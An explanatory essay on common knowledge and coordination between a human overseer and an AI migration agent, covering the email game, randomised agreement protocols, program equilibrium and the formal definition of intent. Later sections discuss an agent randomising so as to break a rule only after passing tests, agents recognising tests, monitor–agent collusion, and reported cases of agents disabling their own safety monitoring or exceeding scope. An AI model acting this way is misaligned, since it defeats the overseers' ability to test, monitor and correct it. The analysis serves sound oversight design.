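The induction starts with an agent that has received nothing. It is about 96% sure (0.2/0.208) that the database failed the check, so it doesn't switch. An overseer without a confirmation thinks it slightly more likely than not that the agent has received nothing and won't switch. She would need to be 91% sure that it will, so she doesn't switch either. An agent that has received "ready" but no reply to its confirmation thinks it slightly more likely than not that she never received the confirmation. So it doesn't switch, and the same argument applies at every later step, however many messages arrive.

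In equilibrium, neither party ever switches, however many confirmations they receive. On an average night when the database is ready, 99 messages get through, and the parties know to dozens of levels that it is ready. But "the database is ready" is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because at each link in the chain one party assigns a probability of less than one half to the cases in which more messages got through.

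The first step works here because the database fails the check much more often than a message goes missing, so a more reliable link only strengthens the argument. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the situation in which no message is sent has a probability of 0.51, so the first step works however unreliable the link is.

The two parties do much better with a single text and no confirmations. The overseer expects no reply, so she stays 99% sure that the text arrived, whereas a missing confirmation would lower her estimate to just under 50%. She can switch after sending "ready" and the agent can switch on receiving it, and neither has a reason to deviate.

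Limiting the number of messages also works. If the exchange always stops after five, the sender of the fifth expects no reply and is 99% sure it arrived. Both parties can then switch if the exchange gets that far. But all five messages arrive on only about 95% of the nights when the database is ready, so a joint switch is still less likely with the confirmations than with a single text.

The result doesn't depend on the odd details of Rubinstein's set-up. *Faulty Communication* shows that it still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet in public but never all at once.

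### Who bears the loss

Morris and Shin distinguish players who pursue their own interests from players who can be relied on to follow a rule. In the second case, the company can choose the best rule for the pair. Suppose it scores a joint switch as 1 and any failed switch as −10, and considers three rules for the database example.

| Rule | Expected value to the company |
|---|---|
| The overseer switches if the database is ready; the agent always switches | −1.2 |
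| The overseer switches if the database is ready; the agent switches if it has received at least one message | 0.712 |
| Each switches if it has received at least one message | 0.705 |

With perfect communication the value would be 0.8. Morris and Shin show that the second rule is the best of all if messages go missing rarely enough. Under the third rule, the agent switches alone if the confirmation goes missing, even though the rule looks more cautious because the overseer waits for that confirmation. Under the second rule, the parties switch together on 99% of the nights when the database is ready, and common p-belief plays no part.

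The rule fails if each party cares only about its own payoff, because an overseer who has received no confirmation would rather not switch. If the agent has received "ready", it then switches alone, but that doesn't lower her payoff.

If she shares the loss, her decision changes. Suppose she has no confirmation and the agent follows the second rule. If she switches, she has a 50.3% chance of losing 10 and a 49.7% chance of gaining 1, so her expected value is about −4.5. If she holds back, there is a 49.7% chance that the agent switches alone, so her expected value is about −5.0. Switching is therefore better for her, even though the agent has probably not received her message. In general, switching is better for her if ε is less than 1/(M + 1), the same condition under which the second rule beats the third.

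Shared goals therefore matter here, although they made no difference to the generals who needed a guarantee without exceptions. An agent that is scored only on its own half of the switch has a reason to hold back when a confirmation is missing. That reason disappears if the agent counts the company's losses as its own and expects the overseer to follow the rule. Even with shared goals, never switching remains an equilibrium, so the company still has to tell both parties which rule to use.

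Morris and Shin report that when players have their own interests, common p-belief is the right substitute for common knowledge in games with finitely many players and actions. If the players can coordinate when the structure of the game is common knowledge, they can almost always coordinate when it is common p-belief, for p close enough to 1. Common p-belief is also necessary for this coordination.

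High probability can't replace common knowledge when there is a continuous range of things to coordinate on. Suppose the overseer and the agent could switch at any moment of the morning, both wanted to switch at nearly the same moment, and the best moment depended on traffic. Morris and Shin describe a game of this kind in which the players can make the best choice if it is common knowledge. If it is only common p-belief, however close p is to 1, the only equilibrium is to make the same choice every time, regardless of which is best.

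### Doubting the other party's logic

The induction in the email game works at every length only if the players' rationality is common knowledge. To hold back after ten confirmations, the overseer must expect the agent to hold back at the previous step because it expects her to hold back at the one before, and so on through about twenty steps. The philosopher Harvey Lederman denies that their rationality is common knowledge. If at some depth in this reasoning the overseer is no longer sure that the agent would follow the argument, she has no proof that it will hold back, and switching may be her best choice.

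A more radical objection is that common knowledge never occurs in the real world and that people can do without it. A fact isn't common knowledge if anyone has the slightest doubt that it is, and nobody is ever free of such doubt. Yet people meet for dinner after exchanging a few texts. One message saying "I will switch at 06:00" is enough to tell the recipient which equilibrium to expect, and the sender has no reason to lie.

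On this view, the email game shows that common knowledge can do harm. Each party wants to require only slightly more confirmations than the other. Similarly, if shops want to undercut each other and their rationality is common knowledge, they must cut their prices as far as they can. If it isn't common knowledge, each charges only a little less than it expects the other to charge. Likewise, an overseer who expects the agent to switch after three confirmations may switch after four, and the two may often succeed.

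This is a good reason to doubt that the email game predicts what real people would do, but it is a poor basis for designing a system because it works only while the parties are bad at predicting each other. An overseer and an agent that understood each other's reasoning very well would get further through the induction, and a high enough common p-belief in each other's rationality might restore the induction.

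They could instead ignore some of the information they have. Suppose each party's screen counts the messages it has received but shows any count of five or more as "5+", and neither party keeps its own count. A party that sees "5+" is at least 99% sure that the other's screen shows it too. Both can then switch when they see "5+", and the induction stops there.

### A secret number and an unknown link

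So far we have assumed that everyone knows how often messages go missing, but Halpern points out that this rate is often very hard to estimate. Morris and Shin add that people who design procedures for computers usually want a limit on failures that holds in every case, not just the highest possible average.

George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found an algorithm that provides such a limit without assuming anything about how often messages go missing. It uses a random number that the parties generate themselves. Aspnes describes the problem as a contest with an adversary who decides which messages arrive but cannot see the random number. The parties exchange messages in R rounds and then decide. If either is against switching, neither may switch. If both are in favour and every message arrives, both must switch. If both are in favour but some messages are lost, the algorithm only has to keep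 the probability of a split, in which one party switches and the other doesn't, below some limit.

For the overseer and the agent, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The overseer's phone picks a whole number from 1 to R at random. This is the key, and she includes it in all her messages.
2. In every round, each party sends the other everything it knows, including its "information level". Both levels start at 0. A party that hears from the other sets its own level to one more than the highest level the other has reported.
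3. After the last round, a party switches if it knows the key, knows that both are in favour, and has a level at least as high as the key.

The information level measures the depth of a party's knowledge. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that a party at level 1 knows what both parties prefer, and a party at level 2 knows that both know these preferences. In general, a party is at level n exactly when it knows Eⁿ⁻¹ of the preferences but not Eⁿ.

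The two levels cannot differ by more than one, because a party can reach level n only after hearing that the other has reached level n − 1. So the parties split only if their levels differ and the key equals the higher one. The adversary determines the levels by choosing which messages are lost, but the key is equally likely to be any number from 1 to R. The probability of a split is therefore at most 1/R.

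Suppose there are 100 rounds and the first 60 go perfectly. In round 61 the agent receives the overseer's message, but the link fails permanently before she receives the agent's. The overseer ends at level 60 and the agent at level 61.

| Key | The overseer | The agent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | Switches | Switches | 60% |
| 61 | Does not switch | Switches | 1% |
| 62 to 100 | Does not switch | Does not switch | 39% |

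A brief fault does much less damage. If only the overseer's message in round 10 is lost, the final levels are 100 and 99. Both parties then switch unless the key is 100, in which case only the overseer does.

### Why the limit cannot be lower

Varghese and Lynch showed that no algorithm for this task can guarantee a probability below 1/(R + 1), which left a small gap. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum closed it in June 2026 by proving that the limit is exactly 1/R.

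The proof follows a chain of runs in which both parties are in favour of switching. Suppose an algorithm allows a split with probability at most e. In any single run, the two parties' probabilities of switching can differ by at most e, since otherwise a split would be more likely than e. If a party cannot tell two runs apart, its probability of switching is the same in both.

If no messages arrive, neither party may switch, because each must allow for the possibility that the other opposes switching. Suppose only the overseer's message to the agent arrives in round 1, and nothing arrives later. The overseer can't tell this run from the one with no messages, so her probability of switching is still zero, and the agent's is at most e. The agent can't tell this run from one in which both messages arrive in round 1 and nothing arrives later, so its probability is at most e there too. The same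 argument with the roles reversed shows that the overseer's is also at most e.

Each further complete round can likewise add at most another e, so after R complete rounds a party's probability of switching is at most R × e. But by then every message has arrived and both parties must switch with certainty, so R × e must be at least 1.

In the worst case, 100 rounds still leave a 1% chance of a split. Reducing that chance to one in a million would take a million rounds, or more than eleven days at one round per second.

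The limit depends heavily on what the adversary may do. If at least one of the two messages is sure to arrive in every round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's argument rules out only error rates below a constant times 3⁻ᴿ after R rounds. Since 3¹³ is about 1.6 million, the argument doesn't rule out an error rate of one in a million within a few dozen rounds or fewer, depending on the constant.

### When losses are independent

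Suppose instead that each copy of a message is lost independently with probability 0.1. If the overseer sends "pause" six times, the probability of losing every copy is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the overseer did this every night, all six copies would be lost about once in 2,700 years.

Repeating the message is also the best the parties can do on such a link. Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum (2026), in *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast*, report a result that they proved in 2025. Two parties each start with a preference, 0 or 1, and have to settle on the same one. If they already agree, they must keep their shared preference even if no messages arrive. Let q be the probability that a message goes missing and s = 1 − q the probability that it arrives. The lowest possible probability of disagreement after r rounds is

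(the smaller of s² + q² and q)ʳ.

If q is 0.1, this is 0.1ʳ. To achieve it, each party chooses 1 if its own preference or anything it has received is a 1, and then repeats this with its new choice. If 1 means "pause", the overseer keeps saying "pause" and the agent pauses as soon as one copy arrives.

If more than half of all messages are lost, a better rule is for each party to adopt the other's preference if it hears it and otherwise keep its own. Parties who disagree then reach agreement only if exactly one message arrives. If both arrive, they swap preferences, and if neither arrives, nothing changes, so the probability that they still disagree after one round is s² + q². When 70% of messages are lost, this probability is 58%, compared with 70% under the first rule.

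The result doesn't carry over directly to larger groups. Fraigniaud and colleagues consider several parties whose broadcasts each reach either everyone or no one. With three or more parties, repeating the best one-round rule is no longer the best way to use several rounds. Another procedure takes two rounds and at most one broadcast per party. Repeating it r times among n parties reduces the probability of disagreement to qʳⁿ. For five copies of the agent and q = 0.1, two repetitions would reduce that probability to one in ten billion.

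If losses are independent, each extra round multiplies the error by q, but in the worst case the error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. A company that picks the wrong model could therefore misjudge its risk by a factor of many thousands.

### Outages, congestion and deliberate silence

In an outage, all the copies go missing together. Suppose the phone network is down all night on one night in a thousand, and on other nights each copy independently goes missing with probability 0.1. The chance that no copy of "pause" arrives is then about 10% with one copy, 0.2% with three and 0.1% with six. More copies can't reduce it below one in a thousand. Sending a copy over a second network would help if that network didn't fail at the same times as the first.

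For a joint switch, the Varghese–Lynch algorithm handles outages well because when a network fails does not depend on the key. If an outage begins during the 100 rounds on one night in a thousand, and no other messages are lost, the parties act differently on at most one night in 100,000. But the algorithm only helps the parties act alike, and it cannot deliver "pause" to an agent that messages cannot reach.

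A congested link is harder to model, because copies sent in quick succession join the same queue and lengthen it. The company should multiply the individual probabilities only if it has measured how losses cluster. The 1/R limit doesn't need this measurement. It holds even if congestion depends on how much the parties send, because both send a message in every round whatever the key is. It requires only that nothing about the traffic, such as message length, reveals the key.

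Neither model covers a party that chooses when to be silent. The agent learns the key from the first message it receives. If the key is 61, it can take part normally for 60 rounds and then stop sending. The overseer stays at level 60, the agent reaches level 61 when her next message arrives, and they are certain to make different decisions. Sending more copies of "pause" also doesn't help if the agent has decided to ignore them.

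Halpern explains that it is usually very difficult to say what a malicious party stands to gain, so computer scientists look for algorithms that work whatever such a party does. The overseer's original rule, to edit the data only after receiving a report that the agent has paused, has this property when the agent stays silent. An agent that withholds the report can keep her waiting all night, but it cannot lead her to edit a table it is still writing to unless it sends a false report.

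## What can be common knowledge before the agent starts

From the start, the overseer and the agent have common knowledge of facts that are true at every point of every run, such as the rule that a paused agent waits for "proceed". The impossibility theorems don't apply to these facts.

This kind of common knowledge doesn't depend on what the parties see. Even parties whose view is always the same blank, a case Halpern and Moses consider, have common knowledge of every fact that is true at all points. An overseer on her first night who has never heard of the pause rule "knows" it in this sense, because the agent follows it in every run. But she cannot plan her repairs around the rule until someone tells her about it. To be useful for oversight, a fact must hold in every run, and both parties must be able to work out what follows from it.

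### A candle and a profession

In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall ask how someone can say "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" and be sure the listener will think of the right film. In principle this takes common knowledge, which means that both people know which film is on, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Yet people don't check these levels one at a time, and Clark and Marshall remark that people can easily lose track of anything beyond the fourth.

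People look instead for a single situation that supports every level at once. Suppose Ann and Bob sit across a table and both look at the candle between them. Ann assumes that Bob sees the candle when she does, that he is paying attention, and that he would draw the same conclusions she would. She can then infer that he knows about the candle, that he knows she knows, and so on indefinitely. If they talk about the candle the next day, she must also assume that he remembers it.

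People can also rely on belonging to the same community. Two psychiatrists who have never met can take Freud's theory of neurosis for granted if everyone in their profession knows it and it is common knowledge between them that both are psychiatrists. The second condition is itself common knowledge, so it also needs a basis. Clark and Marshall suggest that people establish it by being present together, for example when one of them mentions her profession.

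Halpern and Moses apply these ideas to machines. The equivalent of community membership is information that someone puts into the machines before they join the system. Being present together is harder to imitate, because everything in a chat window is a message.

The overseer and the agent therefore have to rely mostly on what the company gives them beforehand. Like the psychiatrists, they also need common knowledge that they belong together. If the program at the other end of the link could be a different agent, or the person sending "pause" could be an impostor, then in some runs the rules they share don't apply.

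### What the company can build in

The company could prepare the overseer and the agent in several ways, each of which needs something different to be true in every run.

| What they share | What would have to be true in every run |
|---|---|
| A fixed protocol | Every agent she might be dealing with follows the protocol in every situation |
| A published specification of behaviour | Every overseer and every agent has the same text and understands it the same way |
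| Training on the specification | The trained model follows the specification whatever input it receives |
| Shared code | Each party has the code that the other is running and can work out what it will do |

A protocol comes closest to meeting its condition if something other than the AI model has to follow it. The company could put a small program, a gate, between the agent and the database. The gate blocks all writing from when "pause" arrives until "proceed" arrives. "Nobody writes while the gate is closed" is then true in every run, whatever the model tries to do, provided the gate has no bugs and the agent has no other route to the database.

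If every overseer must read the published specification before her first shift and every agent receives a copy, an overseer and an agent can have common knowledge that it contains the sentence "the agent waits after a pause". That does not make it common knowledge that the agent will wait.

Training is meant to close this gap. Suppose the developer trains the model until it waits in every test. The tests cover only some of the inputs it could receive, but a fact that is true in every run must hold for all of them. If the agent would resume after some strange error message that nobody tested, there is a run in which it does, and the overseer may be unable to rule that run out. Good test results can justify a high probability that the agent will wait, so they can support common p-belief but not common knowledge.

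### Programs that read each other's code

Code looks more promising because it determines what a program does in every situation, including untested ones. Game theorists have studied what happens when programs can read each other's code.

Suppose the migration agent shares a server with another company's agent. Each agent can hold back or grab as much of the server as possible. If both hold back, each company gets a payoff of 3, and if both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, its company gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because grabbing is better for each company whatever the other's agent does, but both companies would be better off if both agents held back.

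Now suppose each company submits a program that reads the other program's source code before it chooses. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither company could do better by replacing only its own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004. For example, both companies could submit a program that holds back only if the other's code is identical to its own. Each company then gets 3, and one that switched to another program would get at most 1. But a single extra space in one copy would end this cooperation.

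*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will hold back against it. It holds back if it finds one and grabs otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can take advantage of it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. If they simulated each other instead, they would never finish. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system that includes basic arithmetic. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P.

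Let A be "the first FairBot holds back" and B be "the second FairBot holds back".

1. If A is provable, then B is true, because the second FairBot will find the proof and hold back. In the same way, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. If the single statement "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
4. By steps 2 and 3, if "A and B" is provable, then it is true.
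5. The proof system can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, because they follow from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds its proof, and both hold back.

Step 5 may seem to draw its conclusion from too little, so here is why Löb's theorem is true. Write P for "A and B", and let L be a sentence that means "if L is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L, it can prove P. By step 4, P is then true. So if L is provable, then P, which is what L means. The system can therefore prove L, and so it can prove P.

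Like the fixed-point definition of common knowledge, this argument doesn't go through infinitely many levels. This matters because a real program can only search for proofs up to some maximum length, so it couldn't complete an endless series of proofs about proofs. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs still cooperate if the maximum is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked the result in the proof-checking language Lean, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

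Barasz and colleagues show that the FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems, provided those proof systems have enough in common.

Their cooperation doesn't show goodwill, however. Barasz and colleagues prefer another program, PrudentBot, which also checks how its opponent would treat a program that always grabs. PrudentBot holds back against FairBot and copies of itself, but grabs when it meets a program that always holds back. Such a program would treat an overseer who trusted it unconditionally worse than one whose cooperation depended on the program's behaviour.

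### When the code on display is not the code running

Before the FairBots start, each must receive the other's correct code, and the relevant behaviour must have a proof short enough to find. Both sides must also be certain that the displayed code is the code that is running, and each must be certain that the other is certain of this. Barasz and colleagues themselves call the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" artificial.

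Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each program gets only partial information about the other. They still assume common knowledge of which programs the players may submit. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses its program at random, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game, even though the programs can read each other's code.

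In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player can display code other than the code it runs. Suppose the migration agent's company can display code that holds back while running code that grabs. The other company's program responds only to the displayed code, so the migration agent's company always gains by running the code that grabs. The other company then has no reason to hold back, so both grab.

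Cooperation between programs can also be bad for an overseer. If the company uses one AI system to monitor another, it doesn't want the monitor to overlook the other's mistakes in return for a favour. Duclaux and colleagues model this kind of collusion as cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, programs that could learn more about each other cooperated more. The company may therefore want to see both systems' code without letting either system see the other's.

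### Whether reading the weights is enough

An AI agent's behaviour depends mainly on the weights of a neural network, which are usually billions of numbers. If the overseer's company runs the model on its own machines, it can check that it has the right weights file and that the machine has loaded it. If it always does this before the agent starts, then it is true in every run that the weights were checked. But if the model runs on another company's servers, the overseer has to trust that company about which weights are in use.

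Even with the right file, she can't prove that the agent will wait after every pause. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) calls weights opaque, in contrast to ordinary code, which people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify. Researchers can learn a good deal about what parts of a network do, but a proof would have to cover every input the agent could receive.

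Predicting what a program will do can be hard even when the code is short and readable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the code contained no helpful comments or class names, and 84% when every name was scrambled. The models did worse on strategies that made random choices. Newer models may do much better than these, which were from 2025, but a more accurate prediction still wouldn't prove what a program will do.

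The agent has a similar problem with the overseer, since it can't read her code at all. The company can reduce both problems by leaving important decisions to simple programs such as the gate, which the overseer and the agent can both read. They could then prove things about the gate that neither could prove about the other.

### Surprises and updates

A rule can be common knowledge even when the event that triggers it, such as the arrival of a "pause" message, is not. Agreeing on a rule in advance therefore works best when the trigger is something the overseer and agent can both observe without exchanging messages, such as the time on an accurate clock.

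The protocol also covers only the cases the company thought of. Suppose the agent finds at 04:00 that two customers share an account number, which the protocol doesn't mention. The company could add a rule that the agent stops and waits in any case the protocol doesn't cover. This rule can be common knowledge too, but it is only useful if the overseer and the agent agree on which cases are covered. The agent may treat the shared number as an ordinary duplicate and delete one of the records, while the overseer would have expected it to stop.

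Updates cause a different problem. If the company replaces the model at 01:00, a rule that only the old model followed no longer holds at every point. The overseer and the agent would have to learn about the change through messages, like any other new fact. Halpern and Moses give the similar example of a new convention on a computer network, which its designers would like to make common knowledge.

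The company can prepare for updates by requiring every message to state which version of the rules applies to it. An agent that receives "pause, version 3" then knows how to interpret the command, even if the overseer hasn't yet heard about version 4. The agent must keep the old rules, and the way to read the version number must be the same in every version. Any rule that no update may change can remain common knowledge across updates.

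### What a shortened memory loses

A language-model agent can work with only a limited amount of text at a time. On a long task, its software may delete older text or replace it with a summary. What the agent knows afterwards depends on whether its view is its complete history or its current state.

Suppose the overseer tells the agent at 23:00 to keep all the old invoices. At 03:00 the agent's software replaces the conversation with the summary "Customer table finished. Next: invoices." The summary would have been the same if she had never sent the instruction.

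At 04:00 the agent can't tell these two runs apart, because its view is its current state rather than its complete history. It knows only what is true in both runs, so it no longer knows about the instruction. Halpern and Moses note that a party with a complete history always knows what it once knew. This agent doesn't know that it ever knew about the instruction, so nothing prompts it to ask her whether it has missed something.

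Even if the summary mentions the invoices, the overseer may not know that it does. She then no longer knows that the agent knows about her instruction.

Forgetting can also prevent common knowledge from ever existing. Suppose the company sets the agent to keep old invoices on some nights but not others, and the overseer and the agent both receive the correct setting before they start. With perfect clocks, tonight's setting can be common knowledge until 03:00, when a summary removes it from the agent's memory. But if there is any uncertainty about timing, then by Theorem 8 they can't lose common knowledge during a run. Since the setting isn't common knowledge after 03:00, it can't have been common knowledge at 22:00 either.

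Facts that are true at every point of every run remain common knowledge whatever the agent forgets. But a rule may be true only because the agent remembers it. If the only record of a pause is a line in the agent's working text, the agent may resume without "proceed" after a summary drops that line. The pause rule then isn't true in every run, so it was never common knowledge. If the gate stores the pause instead, the rule doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

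According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), it is clear what an AI agent will and won't remember in the cases where forgetting matters, whereas human memory is hard to predict. An agent that always deletes text after a fixed time is easier to predict than one that writes its own summaries, so the overseer can work out which instructions she needs to repeat.

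Sometimes an agent is designed to forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes everything it has learned about the patients it rejects. If it does this in every run, patients and doctors can have common knowledge that it keeps none of this information.

### Not knowing whether it is a test

Before using the agent on real data, the company may test it on a copy of the database. The test is informative only if the agent can't distinguish it from real use. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* adds that the agent must also forget whether it has acted in a simulation before. The company therefore deliberately gives the agent the same view in the test as in real use.

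In real use, the agent then doesn't know that its deletions are permanent or that a person is reading its reports, because neither is true in the test. These facts can't be common knowledge, even if the overseer is certain of them. The pause rule can still be common knowledge, as long as it also holds in tests.

In return, the overseer learns something about real use: if the agent's view determines what it does, it will act the same way in real use as in a test that gives it the same view. This holds only for the views that the tests produce. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can deviate undetectably on any input outside the tests. An agent that recognises tests can therefore behave well in them and differently elsewhere.

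Even perfectly realistic tests can miss an agent that acts at random. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that a single agent can have a reason to randomise only if it forgets things. Suppose an agent would gain by breaking a rule in real use, and the company will use it once if it passes nine tests. The agent can't tell these ten occasions apart and doesn't remember earlier ones. If it always breaks the rule, it fails the first test, and if it never does, it gains nothing. Its best policy is to break the rule with probability 1/10 each time. It then has about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of passing all nine tests, and about a 4% chance of passing them and then breaking the rule in real use.

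## What it takes to know an intent

So far we have assumed that the agent is honest and that its intent can be read from its own state. Without those assumptions, the overseer has to infer what the agent is set to do from messages, logs and the database, a problem that no channel can solve. The agent, in turn, has to infer what she wants from a few words of text.

### Three facts behind one command

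When the overseer sends "pause" at 02:00 so that she can repair addresses, three facts matter:

- She sent "pause".
- She meant it to protect her repairs.
- The agent is set to leave the data alone until she has finished.

The first fact is about a message, and the theorems about channels show who can come to know such facts. With exact clocks and the five-second link, this fact becomes common knowledge at 02:00:05. The second fact is not in the message, because she would have typed the same word to stop a runaway deletion or to save computing costs. A longer message would rule out some of these possibilities, but the agent would have to interpret that message too. The third fact is about what the agent will do and why, and its reply "paused, will wait for you" is only evidence of that.

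An agent can receive every word of an instruction and still misunderstand its purpose. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards. One had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The agent and its user could have had common knowledge of the instruction's wording, but at most the agent believed that the instruction covered the alerts. It could not have known this, because it was false.

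### Acting for a reason

Whether the overseer can know the agent's intent depends on what an intent is. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) refines it. The idea behind both is that an agent intends the outcomes that are its reasons for acting as it does.

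Suppose an agent follows policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation, and could have followed π′ instead. Write U(π) for the value it expects from π, judged by its own aims and beliefs. Write U(π′ | o) for the value it would expect from π′ if outcome o were certain to turn out as it does under π. In its simplest form, the definition is that the agent intends o if there is some alternative π′ for which

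U(π′) < U(π) ≤ U(π′ | o).

An agent that chooses π intends an outcome o if an alternative is worse as things stand but would be at least as good if o were going to happen anyway. Securing o is therefore what makes π worth choosing. If the alternative would be as good only with several outcomes together, the agent intends every outcome in the smallest such set.

This applies to an agent that has received "pause" and can either wait or keep writing. It loses 1 by waiting, because the migration takes longer. It might have either of two aims. With the repairs aim, it gains 10 if the overseer's repairs survive. With the rating aim, it gains 10 if she gives it a good rating in the morning, which she does if the log shows that it waited.

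| | Wait | Keep writing | Keep writing, if the repairs would survive anyway | Keep writing, if the rating would be good anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs aim | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Rating aim | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The agent waits whether it aims to protect the repairs or to get a good rating. If it aims to protect the repairs, it intends them to survive, because it would have kept writing if they were safe anyway. If it aims for the rating, it intends only the good rating, and the survival of the repairs is a side effect. The delay to the migration is a side effect in both cases, because the agent foresees it but would not find writing any more attractive if the delay were guaranteed.

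The two papers differ over which outcomes an agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives the example of an algorithm that wants a user to keep watching. The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep, which it cannot influence. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the case where the user falls asleep, since that is the best outcome its policy can have. The definition in the later paper avoids this result by picking out the outcomes that gave the algorithm a reason for its choice.

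An overseer may not want the agent to have the repairs aim either. If she tells it that she is working on a protected copy, an agent with that aim no longer has a reason to wait, so it ignores "pause". She might prefer an agent that intends to obey the command whatever its purpose. But obeying the wording has its own risks, as the example of the agent told not to send messages shows.

The definition also clarifies what OpenAI doesn't know. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company has not determined whether its agents followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Either kind of agent could turn off the alerts, but an overzealous one intends that no messages go out, while an evasive one intends that the security team learns nothing. A test would have to separate these outcomes, for example by recording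 alerts in a file that the team reads instead of sending messages. An overzealous agent would then have no reason to interfere. OpenAI is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring, and says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

### When two aims leave the same record

Let i be "the agent intends the overseer's repairs to survive". Take two runs that are identical except that the agent has the repairs aim in one and the rating aim in the other. In both runs, the agent receives "pause" at the same moment, sends the same reports and leaves the same log. The overseer sees the same things in both, so she doesn't know i even in the run where i is true.

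On a lossy channel, the overseer and the agent could reach any finite level of knowledge if enough messages arrived, but not common knowledge. Here the overseer fails to reach even the first level, knowing i herself, because she can't distinguish the actual run from one in which i is false. A perfect clock, an exact delay and a thousand acknowledgements wouldn't help her distinguish them, because they are the same in both runs.

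The agent may not know i either. If its view includes its weights, and the weights determine its aim, it knows its aim by definition, although it may be unable to describe it. If its view is only the text it is working with, a differently trained model could have the same view and a different aim. The agent may then give a sincere but wrong answer when asked what it wants.

Watching longer helps only if something happens that makes the two aims lead to different behaviour. Suppose the log is switched off one night, the agent knows this, and it keeps waiting anyway. An agent with the rating aim would have gone on writing, so the overseer can rule that aim out. But she can't yet rule out a third aim, to protect her repairs until the company first gives the agent access to its payment system. Whatever the agent has done so far, some other aim fits all of it but leads to different behaviour after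 an event that hasn't occurred.

This argument works only if every such aim is possible, and most are far-fetched. If the company somehow knew that its training could produce only the repairs aim or the rating aim, the agent's behavior on one night without a log would show which it had. So the overseer's knowledge of the agent's intent depends on which aims she can rule out before she starts watching. She can use tests and logs to choose among the remaining aims, but she can't use them alone to work out which aims are possible.

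Researchers who study real models face the same difficulty, because a model that hides an aim during tests may behave the same in those tests as one that has given it up. In a test of hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because the models were better trained or because they knew they were being evaluated.

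Researchers can still narrow the possibilities. On its alignment blog, Anthropic explains how its researchers judge whether a model missed a harm or recognised it and went ahead, since the two call for different safeguards. They consider what the model seemed to believe, which alternatives it had and what it wrote in its reasoning, and they alter the situation slightly to see how its behaviour changes. For example, they can remove one possible reason for the behaviour and see whether the model still acts the same way, which is close to the comparison in the formal definition. This works best if the model does not recognise that it is being tested.

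### Why a promise needs a known strategy

The overseer could ask the agent what it has decided. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) helps explain what she would already have to know for the answer to be useful. In the paper, a strategy is a complete rule that gives a party's action after every possible history.

Sierra Miranda and Studer consider two parties, one holding the number 0 and the other the number 1, who must agree on one of the two. They exchange their numbers over a reliable link, so both numbers are common knowledge. One party then chooses by taking either the smaller or the larger number, but it doesn't announce its choice, and the other party can't observe it. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the choice is common knowledge if and only if the chooser's strategy is.

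In the migration, the two numbers could be two customer records with the same account number. The overseer and the agent can both see the two records. The agent keeps the older one and doesn't report this.

If the overseer doesn't know the agent's rule, she can't exclude a run in which it keeps the newer record, so she doesn't know its choice. If she knows the rule but the agent doesn't know that she does, the agent must allow for the previous case, so it doesn't know that she knows its choice. The proof continues this way through every level. If a level of knowledge about the rule is missing, the same level of knowledge about the choice is missing too, and one missing level prevents common knowledge. Conversely, if the rule is common knowledge, the agent applies the same rule to the same records at every point reachable by any number of links, so it makes the same choice at all of them.

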